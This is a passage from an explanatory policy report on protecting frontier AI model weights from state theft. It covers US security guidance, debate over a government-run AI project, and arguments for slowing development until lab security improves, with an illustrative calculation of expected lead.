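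By late 2026 the US government had produced mainly guidance. NIST (2026) put the draft SL5 standard and a RAND standard for SL3 on the programme of a July workshop about AI data centres. It has also drafted its own guidance, SP 800-239. According to the law firm Wiley's *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*, the draft divides responsibility among the companies that run data centres, those that rent space in them and those that own the models, with more emphasis on the first group. This could help developers whose weights are stored on other companies' machines. Hiscott and colleagues reported that the White House announced a framework for evaluating advanced models in August but didn't publish it, so outsiders can't tell whether it covers the security of weights.

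Some people want the state to take over the most advanced AI work. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) examines what a national project would need, including secure hardware and counterintelligence, and warns that private labs are vulnerable to Chinese espionage and sabotage. In such a project, the state could pay for SL5 without worrying about competitors and could require controls that companies refuse.

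One argument against a government takeover is that whoever runs a closed site holding the strongest AI could abuse it, and secrecy would make the abuse hard to discover. Ladish thought government involvement was probably necessary but carried its own risks, and preferred a partnership between the state and companies. A takeover might also delay security work for a year or two while officials negotiated contracts and engineers decided whether to stay. Rival states could see it as a military programme and speed up their own. Nevo proposes government-owned buildings with company staff, which would avoid some of these problems, but the government would still control who gets in.

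### Slowing development until security catches up

All the proposals so far are meant to finish the defences sooner. A developer could also delay building models that states badly want to steal. Harjas (2026), in *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China*, argues that American companies shouldn't push AI further until they can keep state hackers out. These companies often justify their pace by the need to stay ahead of China. Harjas argues that if China can steal an automated AI researcher as soon as it exists, the companies will lose their lead just when they might have used it to slow down and make the technology safe.

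Harjas's argument relies partly on how quickly a small security firm broke into OpenAI. The firm didn't reach any model weights, so the break-in isn't strong enough evidence for the argument. Anthropic's own statement that no leading developer is secure against the best state attackers is better evidence.

Situational Awareness' *Lock down the labs* is motivated by the same fear but calls for much stronger security, arguing that the trillions spent on AI would be wasted if China could steal the result. Someone who accepts this argument can still want to continue AI development at full speed. The disagreement is about what to do in the years before the security is ready.

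AI Lab Watch argues that strong security requires coordination, because a company that slowed down alone would fall behind its rivals. Coordination would be hard, since companies can't easily prove how secure they are and each would suspect the others of cutting corners. AI Lab Watch suggests that companies at least say publicly what security they would consider right if they had no competitors.

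A full wait for SL5 would also take about six and a half years on the middle forecast. In mid-2026, open models trailed closed ones at hacking by four to seven months. If a developer's lead is about that long, the developer would lose it during the wait, which would last more than ten times as long.

A short delay may be much more worthwhile than a long one. Suppose a developer is six months ahead and has a 60 percent chance of losing the whole lead to theft. Its expected lead is 6 × 0.4, or 2.4 months. If it waits one month to limit outgoing data and cut access, and this halves the chance of theft to 30 percent, its expected lead rises to 5 × 0.7, or 3.5 months. If the same work takes three months, the expected lead falls to 3 × 0.7, or 2.1 months, so the delay isn't worth it on this measure alone. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a pause probably makes most sense for measures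 that are quick and cut the risk a lot. The calculation also leaves out any harm from the theft beyond the lost lead, such as a terrorist getting the model. Counting that harm would justify waiting longer.

A longer pause would need other countries to slow down too. Smith (2026) argues in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* that China has to be properly frightened of AI as well. There are some signs of concern. jacquesthibs (2026) reports in *Trump on superintelligence* that the Communist Party's theory journal warned in November that AI could threaten human survival. He also reports that Trump said he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails". But the journal didn't call for slowing down, and Zhipu, a leading Chinese company, wants its next model to train itself entirely.

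Slowing the leading companies might help security even without China's agreement. If the best closed models improved more slowly, the open models that attackers can use might too, and defences designed today would last longer. How much longer depends on how much Chinese developers rely on American models, which the agencies' warning about distillation suggests is quite a lot.
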